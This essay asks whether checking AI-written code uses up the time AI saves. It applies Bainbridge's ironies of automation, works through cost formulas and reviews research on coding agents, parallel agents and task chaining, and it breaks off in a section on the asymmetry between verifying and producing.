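# Does checking AI-written code use up the time it saves? Bainbridge's ironies of automation and the expert reviewer

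## What Bainbridge argued and how AI-written code is checked

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", a group of problems that appear when a machine takes over a job and a person stays on to supervise it. She had industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in mind. Many programmers now work under a similar arrangement, in which an AI system writes the code and a person decides whether it is fit to use. That decision takes time, sometimes a lot. Bainbridge never asked whether it could take so much that an expert gains nothing from the AI, but her account of what supervision demands of the supervisor is a good place to start on that question.

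Over Christmas 2025 Matteo Collina began work on a virtual file system for Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. A virtual file system lets a program treat data in memory as though it were files on a disk. Collina sits on the project's technical steering committee, so he knows the code about as well as anyone. In *Why Node.js needs a virtual file system*, on the blog of Platformatic, a company he co-founded, he wrote that the project grew to almost 14,000 lines of code across 66 files, a change that would normally take months of full-time work. He had built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI system, which he used for the tedious parts: the several variants of every file operation, the tests and the documentation. When InfoQ published *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026), the proposal had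 reached about 19,000 lines across 100 files, and the Node.js community was arguing about both the feature and how Collina had produced it.

An experienced developer who has to approve or reject that change would need more than 47 hours to read it once at 400 lines an hour, a pace picked only for illustration. That is still far less than months of writing, so the AI seems to have saved a good deal of time. But one reading may not make her sure of the code. She could rely on the tests, though Claude Code helped to write those too. She could also study the risky files and skim the rest, or decide that Collina's judgement is good enough. Each of these shortcuts saves time but makes it more likely that a fault gets through.

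### How people check code

Many software teams let nobody change their shared codebase alone. A developer who wants to make a change submits a pull request, a proposal that shows the new lines beside the old ones. That developer is the author, even if an AI wrote every line at their request. A colleague, the reviewer, reads the proposal, asks questions, requests corrections, and approves or rejects it. Once approved, the change is merged, or added to the shared codebase.

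Tests do part of the checking. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test for a file system might try to open a deleted file and confirm that an error comes back. Projects commonly run all their tests on every pull request, which takes almost no human time. But tests catch only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for, and passing them is no evidence that the design is sensible or that the next person will understand the code.

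Older tools completed a programmer's half-typed line. A coding agent takes a task in ordinary language, searches the codebase for the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, with little human input. The programmer may see only the finished change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) studies pull requests from such agents, including Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It draws on earlier work by Li and colleagues, who describe software as moving from human-authored and agent-assisted to agent-authored and human-reviewed.

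The author is therefore supposed to check AI-written code before submitting it, and the reviewer checks it afterwards. Checking here means any human work that goes into deciding whether the code is right, such as reading it, running the program by hand, or working out what a strange line is for. An expert author or reviewer has long experience of both programming and the particular codebase, so an experienced programmer in her first week on the Node.js codebase would not yet be an expert in this sense.

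The volume of AI-written code is already large. Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that code per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April, up from 25% in 2024. The share is much lower in open-source projects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) put the AI-attributed share of commits (saved changes) in a set of projects at 6.7% in March 2026, up from 1.6% in December.

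All of these figures measure the amount of code, not time. But no engineer has 45 times as many hours for reading. The 45-fold increase therefore means that either people give most of that code far less attention per line than they gave code in 2024, or something other than a person does much of the checking.

### A paper about plants and cockpits

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process industries, where automatic controllers keep temperatures, pressures and flows within limits. An operator monitors the controllers and, if they are not working properly, calls someone more experienced or takes over. Taking over means steadying the process by hand, finding out what has gone wrong, and then either shutting the plant down or bringing it back to normal. Bainbridge also used examples from the flight deck, where a pilot has much the same role in relation to an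 autopilot.

The paper is only five pages long, but Barry Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by November 2016. He places it in the aftermath of the serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States in 1979. The finding that operators' errors had contributed to the accident led managers, designers and regulators to call for systems without human operators. Bainbridge was one of several researchers who explained why following that advice could make matters worse.

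Bainbridge begins the paper by defining an irony as a "combination of circumstances" with a result that is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". Her main irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator, when one would expect the operator to matter less. Her paradox is that automation gives the operator a task that only someone in on-line control, who has been running the process by hand all along, could do.

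Some later readers have given "irony" a stronger meaning than Bainbridge did. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, attribute to her a definition on which an irony is a solution that expands the problem it was meant to solve. This reading has some support, since she warns in her abstract that automation "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". But more problems with the operator need not mean more hours of work. A plant could need operators who are more skilled and more harassed than before, and still need far fewer of them. Bainbridge's own definition does not imply a net loss of time, though someone who applies the stronger one to programming is likely to think she predicted one.

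### What the supervisor is up against

Bainbridge did not number her ironies. Hollnagel and Dekker count three main ones, but a finer division gives seven claims. The finer division is better for programming because evidence about developers could easily support one claim and refute a related one.

Bainbridge argued that designers who think people are unreliable and inefficient will automate everything they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. She called what is left "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and pointed out that designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them. In one plant, for example, normal running and shut-down might be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. She added that taking away the easy parts of a job can make its difficult parts more difficult. A developer in this position hands routine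 changes to an AI agent and keeps the vague requirements and the bugs that nobody can reproduce.

Bainbridge argued that operators lose both physical skills and knowledge when they don't use them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only been monitoring may now perform like the novice, and he will have trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own last clumsy adjustment. Knowledge is also harder to recall when it is rarely used, like a school subject that one passed an examination in and has not thought about since, and operators build up this sort of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators,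 which the next generation would not have. When a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the work requires more skill than average. She suggested regular hands-on control and simulator practice as remedies.

Even an operator who has kept all his skills can lack context. Someone who runs a process by hand keeps a picture of it in his head, made up of the results of his earlier predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, in a form that helps with later ones. This picture takes time to build. As evidence, Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has not had that time, so he has to act on minimal information until he can check and think. The reviewer who opens a 19,000-line change is in a similar state,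 although the code, unlike a running process, does not change while she reads it.

Citing Mackworth's 1950 laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Watching for unlikely faults is therefore a job for an automatic alarm, but then she had to ask who notices when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't help much, she argued, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also stop monitoring effectively once the automatic system has worked well for a long time. It is uncertain how well these findings apply to code review. A reviewer whose last two hundred agent-written changes were fine has good reason to relax, but a page of code always contains something to read, unlike a dial that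 rarely moves.

Bainbridge called it "a more serious irony" that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure that it does the job well. She saw two difficulties. First, the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays and is hard in, for example, a batch process whose variables must follow a particular path over time. Second, a computer working to fully specified rules decides faster than a person can, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions are acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use, and Bainbridge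 concluded that he had "an impossible task".

That argument depends heavily on the check happening "in real time". A reviewer who could never have invented an agent's clever algorithm may still be able to confirm in an afternoon that it returns the right answers. Recognising a correct result is often, but not always, easier than producing one. Code that is wrong only under rare conditions, for example, is hard for her to check.

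Readability at a cost is the price of letting a person check the details after all. If the operator must follow the computer's individual decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and criteria, and at a rate, that he can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically". Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its steps to find out where they part company. Suppose a controller could hold a reactor steadiest by nudging forty valves at once, many times a second. A designer who wants a human check on it might have to accept a slower scheme that moves a few valves in a sensible order. In programming the same bargain turns up when a team insists that an agent split its work into small, plainly written changes, even though one dense change would run faster or arrive sooner. Here the cost falls on the machine's side of the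 work, where it is easy to overlook. (She made a related point about automation that conceals a developing failure by compensating for it.)

### Duplicate work, and when help pays

Bainbridge made the claim about duplicate work in a single sentence. She had been discussing how to keep operators alert, and had warned against staging computer failures for this purpose because operators would stop trusting the system. She then cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which the whole system performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

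This is the closest her paper comes to the complaint that checking AI-written code uses up the time it saves. A reviewer who works out how she would have written the change, and then compares the agent's version with her own, has done the original job plus a comparison. But the evidence is thin. Bainbridge cites a talk at a NATO symposium in Roskilde, Denmark, and does not describe the task or give the number of participants or the size of the effect. Ephrath published an article on pilot workload in the same year, but it is a separate piece of work. Bainbridge's summary also covers only how well the system performed, not how long anything took.

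None of her other claims is directly about the effort that checking adds. Some suggest indirectly that checking takes longer, since a reviewer with rusty skills or no picture of the code will presumably be slower. Others could suggest the opposite. Her point about watching for rare faults implies that reviewers will miss some, but it doesn't necessarily imply lost hours, because an inattentive reviewer works fast. The tasks left to people are harder on average, but there may be fewer of them. If a developer's week holds thirty hours of easy work and ten of hard work, and an agent takes all the easy work, only the ten hard hours remain.

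Bainbridge was concerned with whether operators could rescue the plant when necessary, and with how the job affected their skill, health and morale. She barely discussed saving labour, and never wrote that automation saves no time. She discussed time mainly as the seconds or minutes available in an emergency, and remarked in her conclusion that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. To use her argument to predict whether automation saves time overall, a reader has to add assumptions about how long checking takes.

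Bainbridge also reported evidence that computer help can be worth having. In *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, Ephrath and Young (1981) compared people working the controls with people supervising an automatic controller. The simpler task was to hold one signal steady, and its behaviour would suddenly change. People working the control noticed the change within about a second, while those who only watched took three to five times as long. In a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex, pilots did better with the autopilot on. Bainbridge inferred from these results that computer aid is best used when workload is high.

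An earlier cockpit experiment helps explain the reversal. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found that pilots' workload was lowest when they only monitored an automatic approach and highest when they were flying. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, reports that the study's 15 professional pilots were slower to notice a failure on an axis they were steering by hand (sideways or up-and-down) than on one the autopilot controlled. The only failures they missed were on axes under manual control. Gawron's review mistakenly reverses the workload result, but its account of detection is consistent with the other findings. Flying a landing by hand apparently used up the attention pilots needed to notice failures.

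Gawron also quotes a conjecture by the engineer William Rouse that could explain both halves. Doing a task yourself helps you spot failures if it gives you useful clues and leaves you enough attention to use them. Otherwise it is just extra work. A programmer's clues are what they learn about a problem by writing the code, such as an unusual case that turns up halfway through, and someone who only reads the agent's version may never come across them. Writing a small fix in a familiar file yourself is quick and instructive, but writing 19,000 lines of file-system variants would be neither. Rouse's conjecture may also explain why Ephrath's operators and pilots fared so differently. The pilots had handed over the flying, while the operators were still making every decision themselves. That explanation is a guess, given how little survives of the 1980 study, but if it is right, the outcome depends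 on whether the checker hands over the task.

Bainbridge qualified the rule that help is worthwhile when workload is high. She cited Johannsen and Rouse, whose pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. So the kind of load matters as well as the amount. She also quoted Sinaiko's 1972 observation that the men in his study seemed content to let the computer take most of the responsibility for assigning tasks when loads were light, but stepped in and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If developers behave like that, they will take work back from the agent in their busiest weeks, when handing it over would have saved them the most time.

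## How to work out whether checking leaves any time saved

A developer who hands a task to a coding agent saves time if everything she still has to do takes less time than writing the code herself. That includes prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its code and repairing its mistakes. People often leave out some of this time, and counting it can turn an apparent gain into a loss.

### The author's own time

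For one task, the author's saving is:

saving = W − (P + Q + V + r × F)

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W | Time to write the code by hand | 120 minutes |
| P | Time spent prompting | 10 minutes |
| Q | Time spent idle while the agent works | 5 minutes |
| V | Time spent checking | 30 minutes |
| r | Chance that the code needs repair | 0.4 |
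| F | Time a repair takes | 45 minutes |

Repairs take 18 minutes on average (0.4 × 45), so the task takes 63 minutes with the AI and the author saves 57. If the other numbers stay the same, her break-even checking time, at which the saving disappears, is 87 minutes. That is nearly three times what she spends now.

Now suppose the author is an expert who could have written the code in 60 minutes. She would lose 3 minutes by using the same AI. This assumes that she needs the full 30 minutes to check, but she may need less. If she could check in 15, she would save 12 minutes. Expertise therefore reduces the saving only if it shortens writing by more than it shortens everything else. That seems likely for someone who knows the codebase so well that she can type a fix straight in, because she would still have to read the agent's version. Experts usually work faster by hand and are also better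 at catching errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar result with a mathematical model, in which the first trait gives people less reason to delegate and the second gives them more.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) put real times into a formula much like this one in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations. Experts reported that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average, and graders took 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. The formula assumes that an expert who doesn't prefer the AI's version redoes the whole task. GPT-5 produced its versions about 90 times as fast as the experts, but after including the time for reviewing and redoing, the work would have been only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, the experts would have lost time.

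Under that rule, the AI saves time only if its success rate is higher than review time divided by working time, which here is 109/404, or about 27% (ignoring the few minutes the model runs). GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons and GPT-4o won 12.5%. Retrying doesn't make a weak model save time, because the expert has to review every new attempt. With unlimited attempts, GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.39 times, but an expert using GPT-4o takes more than twice as long as she would alone. Both models are old now, and most of the tasks were not programming. But even if a better model's every attempt were acceptable, an expert who spent 109 minutes reviewing each one could work at most 3.7 times as fast as before.

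The author decides how long to check, so the task alone does not determine V. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker redoes work only where she detects an error, so less checking also means less repair. In the example above, an author who checks nothing spends 15 minutes on the task and saves 105, which is the most she can save counting only her own time on the task.

### Colleagues' time and missed faults

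Any extra time the reviewer spends on AI-written code also comes off the saving. The rest doesn't, because a colleague would have reviewed handwritten code as well. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of research on coding agents, cites a Google finding that developers there spend about 60 minutes of active work on an average change of their own between sending it for review and submitting it. If an AI-written change also took 60 minutes at this stage, none of that time would reduce the saving.

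Suppose the AI-written change in the example takes the reviewer 15 minutes longer to check than a handwritten one. The saving falls from 57 minutes to 42. Suppose also that each missed fault eventually takes somebody 20 hours to trace, fix and clean up after. If AI-written changes contain a missed fault 2 percentage points more often than handwritten ones, this adds an average of 24 minutes of work per task, and the saving falls to 18 minutes. If the difference is 5 percentage points, it adds 60 minutes, and the team loses an average of 18 minutes per task.

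The saving falls to zero if the fault rate rises by 3.5 percentage points. A team that did thirty such tasks a month would see about one more fault a month, which it could easily put down to bad luck. The team could therefore lose time for a good while as everyone on it sincerely reported that the AI made them faster. This result depends heavily on the figure of 20 hours per fault. A fault in an internal chart might take ten minutes to fix, while the harm from a leaked customer database can't sensibly be measured in hours. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

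Bhati proposes a measure called the "verification tax", which is the cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. It is a reasonable way to make these costs visible, but it can't show whether the AI saves time. If the cost of generating code halves and nothing else changes, the tax doubles, even though checking takes the same amount of time.

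The person who saves time may not be the one harmed by the faults. Huang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational worker can gain by delegating and checking lightly while her employer loses, because the employer has more at stake in the result. They illustrate their model with data from a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case but fully matched the expert diagnosis in 15 cases instead of 17. A difference of two cases is far too small to establish anything, but timing alone would have shown a clear gain.

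### The premise missing from Bainbridge's argument

If Bainbridge is right, skill loss and lost context raise V and F in the formula, and the difficulty of watching for rare faults raises the number of missed faults. All three reduce the time saved, but her claims don't determine by how much. If lost context doubled checking time in the example from 30 minutes to 60, the author would still save 27 minutes.

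To get from her claims to the conclusion that experts save nothing, one has to add a premise:

*Checking the code to the required standard, plus any extra review and missed faults, takes at least as much time as remains after subtracting prompting, waiting and repair from the time to write the code by hand.*

Prompting and waiting usually take little time, so this condition roughly means that checking takes nearly as long as doing the work again. The operators in Ephrath's study met the condition because they kept making every decision themselves. Bainbridge did not argue that supervisors in general do this.

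The premise is plausible when most of the work lies in finding the right answer. Suppose a bug appears only when two users save the same record at the same moment. The fix may be only three lines long, but working out which orders of events are possible can take hours, and someone who wants to be sure of the agent's three lines has to work that out as well. The premise is also likely to hold for small fixes in code that the author knows thoroughly, because W is so low.

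It is much less plausible that checking uses up the time saved when work is long to write but quick to confirm. Collina's many variants of each file operation are probably like this, at least in part, because their behaviour can be compared with that of the ordinary file operations already in Node.js. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models how much human effort AI-assisted work needs. The model assumes that checking time grows with the amount of output, but Liang notes that automated tests and formal proofs can break this link.

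The standard the code must meet matters as much as the task. Huang and colleagues assume that each further bit of checking takes more effort than the last: the first few minutes catch the obvious errors, and the deepest checks involve working out the answer independently. Checking might therefore use up the time saved on code for a pacemaker, but not on the same code in a weekend project. When proper checking takes too long, people don't necessarily go back to writing by hand. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which gives firms a reason to use the output unverified. Firms that do so save time, at least at first, but faults appear later.

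Skill loss can make the AI appear to save more time. If an expert gets out of practice and would now need 150 minutes to write what used to take her 120, W rises and the AI appears to save her 30 minutes more, even though she has gained nothing. Anyone measuring the saving over several years has to decide whether to base W on her current skill or on the skill she would have had without the AI.

### Hours worked and days elapsed

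People who disagree about whether AI saves time are sometimes measuring different things. The first formula counts the author's hours, which METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, also measured in its experiments with experienced developers. Total labour hours also include the time spent by the reviewer and by whoever repairs the missed faults. Calendar time runs from the start of the task until the change reaches its users, including nights, weekends and any days the change sits in a queue.

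A team can save working time and still deliver later. Suppose the author in the example finishes 57 minutes sooner, but her team now produces so many changes that each waits three days for review instead of two. The team saves somewhat less time than she does, and users get the feature a day later. Bhati similarly distinguishes how fast developers generate changes from how fast trustworthy changes reach users.

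A team using AI may also meet a deadline sooner without saving any labour. Liang models teams whose members work in parallel with AI agents, and finds that a task four times as large takes only about twice as long on the calendar but still needs four times the total human effort. Effort can grow in proportion to the size of the task even when AI saves labour. If AI halves the human effort a task takes, it also halves the effort for a task twice as large.

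### Running several agents at once

Developers can use the time they spend waiting for a coding agent. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly run several agents in parallel. Most typically had three sessions open, and they usually started another because they were waiting for the first. One developer said that when he ran five or six at a time, he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

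In the formula, this removes Q from the author's hours and leaves the other terms unchanged. With the original numbers, she gains at most 5 minutes a task, and she loses that gain if she takes more than 5 minutes to remember what each agent was doing. The gain is much larger when agents run for a long time. If the agent in the example needed an hour instead of 5 minutes, an author who sat and waited would save only 2 minutes. An author who filled the whole hour with other useful work would save 62 minutes, or 52 if switching between tasks took her 10.

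*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004), a study of people directing simulated robots, estimates how many robots one person can keep busy by dividing the time a robot works usefully after each instruction by the time the person must spend on it. Here the agent works for 60 minutes and needs 58 minutes of prompting, checking and repair, so she can keep about one agent busy. On average, one agent runs while she deals with the output of another. To keep three running, she would have to cut her own time to about 20 minutes a task, and checking is the easiest part to cut.

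Even that estimate is probably generous, because the attention each agent needs should grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood pointed out that the operator has to keep track of all the robots, decide which one needs help, and recall its situation before helping. Agents also compete for the person's attention. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), two coding agents need the same person at the same time, and one needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report. If one agent asks something it could have looked up, another with a question only the person can answer has to wait.

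Better tools can reduce some of this overhead. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a planning screen and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. In short coding tasks, the developers completed tickets at a 63% higher rate than with their usual tools, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard helped them keep up with the agents, but that is different from knowing whether the code is right. The study also did not compare them with people who wrote the code by hand.

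### When several steps share one check

An author can also save checking time by checking less often. The agents in *ParallelPilot* work side by side, but an agent can also carry out several steps in a row before anyone checks the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic theory of when this is worthwhile.

The model represents a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do each step by hand, or prompt an AI to do it and check the output, and she repeats the attempt until it succeeds. The average time she spends on a step is her time per attempt, including any checking, divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If an attempt takes her 15 minutes and works 90% of the time, the step takes her 16.7 minutes on average.

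The AI may also carry out a run of steps, called a chain, passing its output directly from one step to the next without anyone looking at it. The person prompts for and checks only the final result, so adding a step adds no checking. But if any step fails, the whole attempt fails.

Suppose a developer has to change how a program stores its records, update the code that reads them, and move the old records across. Each step would take her 40 minutes by hand, or 15 minutes per attempt with an AI that succeeds 90% of the time. If she checks each step separately and repeats any that fail, the three steps take 50 minutes on average instead of 120. If the AI does all three before she checks, and each attempt at the whole chain also takes 15 minutes, an attempt succeeds 73% of the time and the work takes about 21 minutes on average. With an AI that succeeded at each step only half the time, the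 chain would average 120 minutes, the same as doing the work by hand.

The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. Demirer and colleagues compare two jobs with equal numbers of easy and hard steps. Each step takes 5 units of time by hand and 1 unit per attempt with AI. The AI always succeeds at the easy steps but succeeds at the hard ones only a tenth of the time. A ten-step job takes 50 units entirely by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, each easy step needs its own check and the job takes 30 units. If the easy steps all come first, one check covers all five and the job takes 26. A developer whose routine work is constantly interrupted by decisions the agent gets wrong will therefore gain less than one whose routine work comes in a block.

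Chaining also explains why the gains can arrive suddenly. If the division of work is fixed, a better AI lowers the cost smoothly. But a firm can choose among many divisions, and long chains are very sensitive to reliability because the success rates multiply. According to Liang, a sequence of a hundred steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds as a whole only 37% of the time. As the AI improves, a long chain goes from too unreliable to use to the cheapest option, and the firm reorganises the work around it.

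Demirer and colleagues show this with a two-step job whose cost depends on both the time and the skill it requires. On their scale of AI quality from 0 to 1, the firm does everything by hand up to 0.25, at a cost of 18. From 0.25 to 0.77, it uses AI for the easier step, and the cost falls gradually to about 12.5. Above 0.77, it chains both steps, and by 0.9 the cost is close to 4. From 0.77 onward, each small improvement in the AI cuts the cost more than thirty times as fast as it did just before, though there is no sudden drop at that point. Some of the reduction comes from employing a less skilled worker rather than from saving time.

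The authors also found that in data on many occupations, steps done by AI tend to be next to each other, as the theory predicts. But they used an AI model to order each occupation's steps, and they did not measure how long anyone spent checking.

For programming, the model's weak point is its assumption that checking the final result takes no longer when the chain has more steps. That is reasonable if the developer can run the program and see that all the old records are there, but not if she has to read the code, because three steps produce more code than one. The model also assumes that she always recognises a failed attempt, so it leaves out missed faults. Even if one test at the end satisfies her, the colleague who approves her pull request still receives every line the chain produced.

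## Three answers to whether checking uses up the saving

Programmers and researchers disagree about whether an expert can check AI-written code much faster than she could write it herself. Some think that checking uses up the time the AI saves. Others think that most of the saving remains, partly because code is much easier to supervise than a chemical plant. Still others think that the expert saves time but her colleagues spend more time reviewing her work.

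### Checking uses up the saving

Typing is a small part of a programmer's job. Most of the effort goes into understanding the problem and working out a solution, and someone who has to vouch for an AI's code needs that understanding as much as someone who writes it. On this view, the AI does the typing but leaves the programmer with most of the work. Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?*, quote a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News who wrote that the part of the job that needs speeding up is "conceiving the solution", and that having to check the code immediately cancels any time saved.

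Reading someone else's code can even take longer than writing your own. A developer who wrote the code remembers which parts she was unsure about, so she knows where to look when it fails, but she has no such memory of code an AI wrote. In one experiment with Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as the programmer types, participants reported that they could not use their intuition about where a bug might be, and some rewrote the code or abandoned it.

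The Hacker News commenter asserts that checking leaves no saving, but Sarkar and colleagues don't claim this. They surveyed early research and experience reports on tools like Copilot, and concluded that checking becomes "a major bottleneck" when code is quick to generate. They also found that many programmers reported the tools greatly shortened their work. One thought reading code was much quicker than writing it, but usually avoided suggestions of more than two lines after some bad experiences with longer ones. Avoiding long suggestions reduces checking time, but it doesn't help someone who has to review a 19,000-line pull request.

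In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) made a fuller attempt to apply Bainbridge's ideas to AI tools. They give four reasons why people lose productivity: they shift from producing work to evaluating it, the tools rearrange their work in unhelpful ways, suggestions interrupt them, and automation makes easy tasks easier but hard tasks harder. The first reason bears most directly on checking, and they base it partly on the Copilot experiment, in which Vaithilingam and colleagues had 24 programmers use both Copilot and ordinary autocomplete. With Copilot, the programmers more often failed to finish their tasks, and when they did finish they were no faster. Some spent a long time debugging badly flawed code without success. Even so, 19 of the 24 preferred Copilot.

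Simkute and colleagues also describe a study of air traffic controllers who used unreliable software to help them predict conflicts between aircraft. The controllers could not monitor the software effectively and detected conflicts better without it. This result is close to Ephrath's, and the participants were professionals doing their own job, but it concerns accuracy rather than hours.

The Copilot experiment is better evidence about time, since the AI saved none on average. However, the tool was a 2022 autocomplete that could not run, test or correct its own code. One of the four reasons, interruption by suggestions, also fits coding agents less well. An agent that works alone for an hour does not interrupt a programmer with half-finished suggestions, although a programmer who runs five agents at once will get many interruptions.

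Simkute and colleagues write only that AI can lower productivity "in some cases", and they cite several studies in which it raised productivity. They spend much of the paper on how to design better tools, which assumes that designers can avoid at least part of the loss.

Mica Endsley, a researcher on how people work with automation, argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that many of the problems Bainbridge described apply equally to AI, and adds five more. One is that the more intelligent and adaptable an AI system is, the harder it is for people to understand. Another is that people get worse at compensating for a system's weaknesses as it becomes more capable, partly because they can't tell when they have lost track of what is going on. She cites her own analysis of 37 studies, which found very little correlation between how well people thought they understood a situation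 and how well they actually did.

If reviewers are like that, some will feel they have understood a change and stop reading too soon, which would make checking quicker but worse. Endsley also writes that automation may reduce manual workload much of the time while often increasing mental workload at critical moments. If this is true of programming, we might expect AI to save time on most days and cause a lot of trouble on a few.

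Friedrichsen's two-part essay on AI agents, *AI and the ironies of automation*, comes closest to supplying the premise missing from Bainbridge's argument, that proper checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. He writes that a person can monitor an AI properly only if she does the same work all day, which she can't do because the AI is now doing it. His point is that supervisors need practice to keep their skills, though taken literally the claim would mean that good supervision takes a full working day on top of the AI's. He thinks that experts who only supervise will gradually turn into beginners, and that the damage is not visible yet because most of them started using agents only months ago. He draws no conclusion about whether they save time in the meantime.

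McCabe, Björkman and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Programming Automation*, also find parallels with Bainbridge, but their small pilot study of novices is weak evidence about experts. The writers who apply Bainbridge to AI mostly argue that it changes the work or makes supervision harder, and only the Hacker News commenter claims that checking uses up the whole saving. A scholar does propose something that strong, but about law. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) hypothesises that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater burden of verification, so AI will often have negligible value to lawyers.

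### The saving survives

A pull request does nothing until someone approves it, whereas a reactor keeps heating up while its operator works out what has gone wrong. The reviewer can run the code on a copy of the data, ask a colleague about it, and take a break, and the code will be the same when she returns. If she approves faulty code, the team can often restore the earlier version within minutes.

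Bainbridge expected such differences to matter. She wrote that the right remedy depends on, among other things, how fast the process changes and how simple and cheap it is to shut down. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she advised doing it automatically. An operator can do it by hand if the process will tolerate several minutes' delay while he finds out what is happening. Her difficult cases included an aircraft in flight, which nobody can switch off, and a pressurised-water reactor, in which a failure may develop within seconds. Rejecting a pull request is about as simple and cheap as a shutdown can get, and most pull requests can wait for days.

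A code reviewer also usually works without time pressure, the condition under which Bainbridge thought people could be "impressive problem solvers". On this view, Bainbridge's warnings were true because they concerned emergencies, and people who apply them to programming overlook this.

This argument is reasonable, but it mostly shows that a person can supervise an AI that writes code, not that they can do it quickly. A reviewer who spends a calm hour understanding the code will do a better job than an operator who has thirty seconds, but that hour still reduces the time the AI saves. Bainbridge's remark summed up a discussion of displays and computer assistance, and she gave no figures for how long unhurried people take.

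Programming does sometimes resemble running a plant. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, part 2, Friedrichsen accepts that we should ask how strict the time limits are before comparing the two, but he thinks people who supervise AI will have to make quick decisions under stress more often than we expect. Suppose an agent's change has gone live and is corrupting customers' orders at two in the morning. The damage grows while the programmer on call reads code she has never seen. Restoring the old version will stop further damage, but it won't repair the corrupted orders or take back any data that has leaked.

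Even if checking is possible, defenders of the saving still need to show that it takes little time. One argument is that a team need not check everything equally carefully. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) recommends giving a change to a configuration file a glance and an automatic scan for suspicious patterns. For code that handles payments, he recommends tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check, and a person who is responsible for that system.

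This can save a lot of time. If a full check takes 60 minutes, ten changes need ten hours. If eight of them are low-risk and need only 5 minutes each, the total falls to 2 hours 40 minutes. But somebody has to know in advance which eight are low-risk. A configuration change that looks harmless but disables a password check will get only 5 minutes.

A team can also check what the code does instead of how it does it. Bainbridge gave similar advice about using a computer to catch an operator's mistakes. Unless the operator must follow a specific sequence, she wrote, it is better to check the effects of his actions, because this makes no assumptions about his strategy. The advice applies equally well when people check a computer's work. A test that confirms a deleted file no longer opens works whatever method the agent used to delete it, so nobody has to follow the agent's reasoning.

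### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of this optimism rests on the more general idea that a right answer is easier to recognise than to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an extreme example. Finding two 1000-digit prime numbers from their product alone is practically impossible, but you can check a proposed answer in a split second. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable where checking is this much easier than producing. Wei says in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly check whether the site is working properly.

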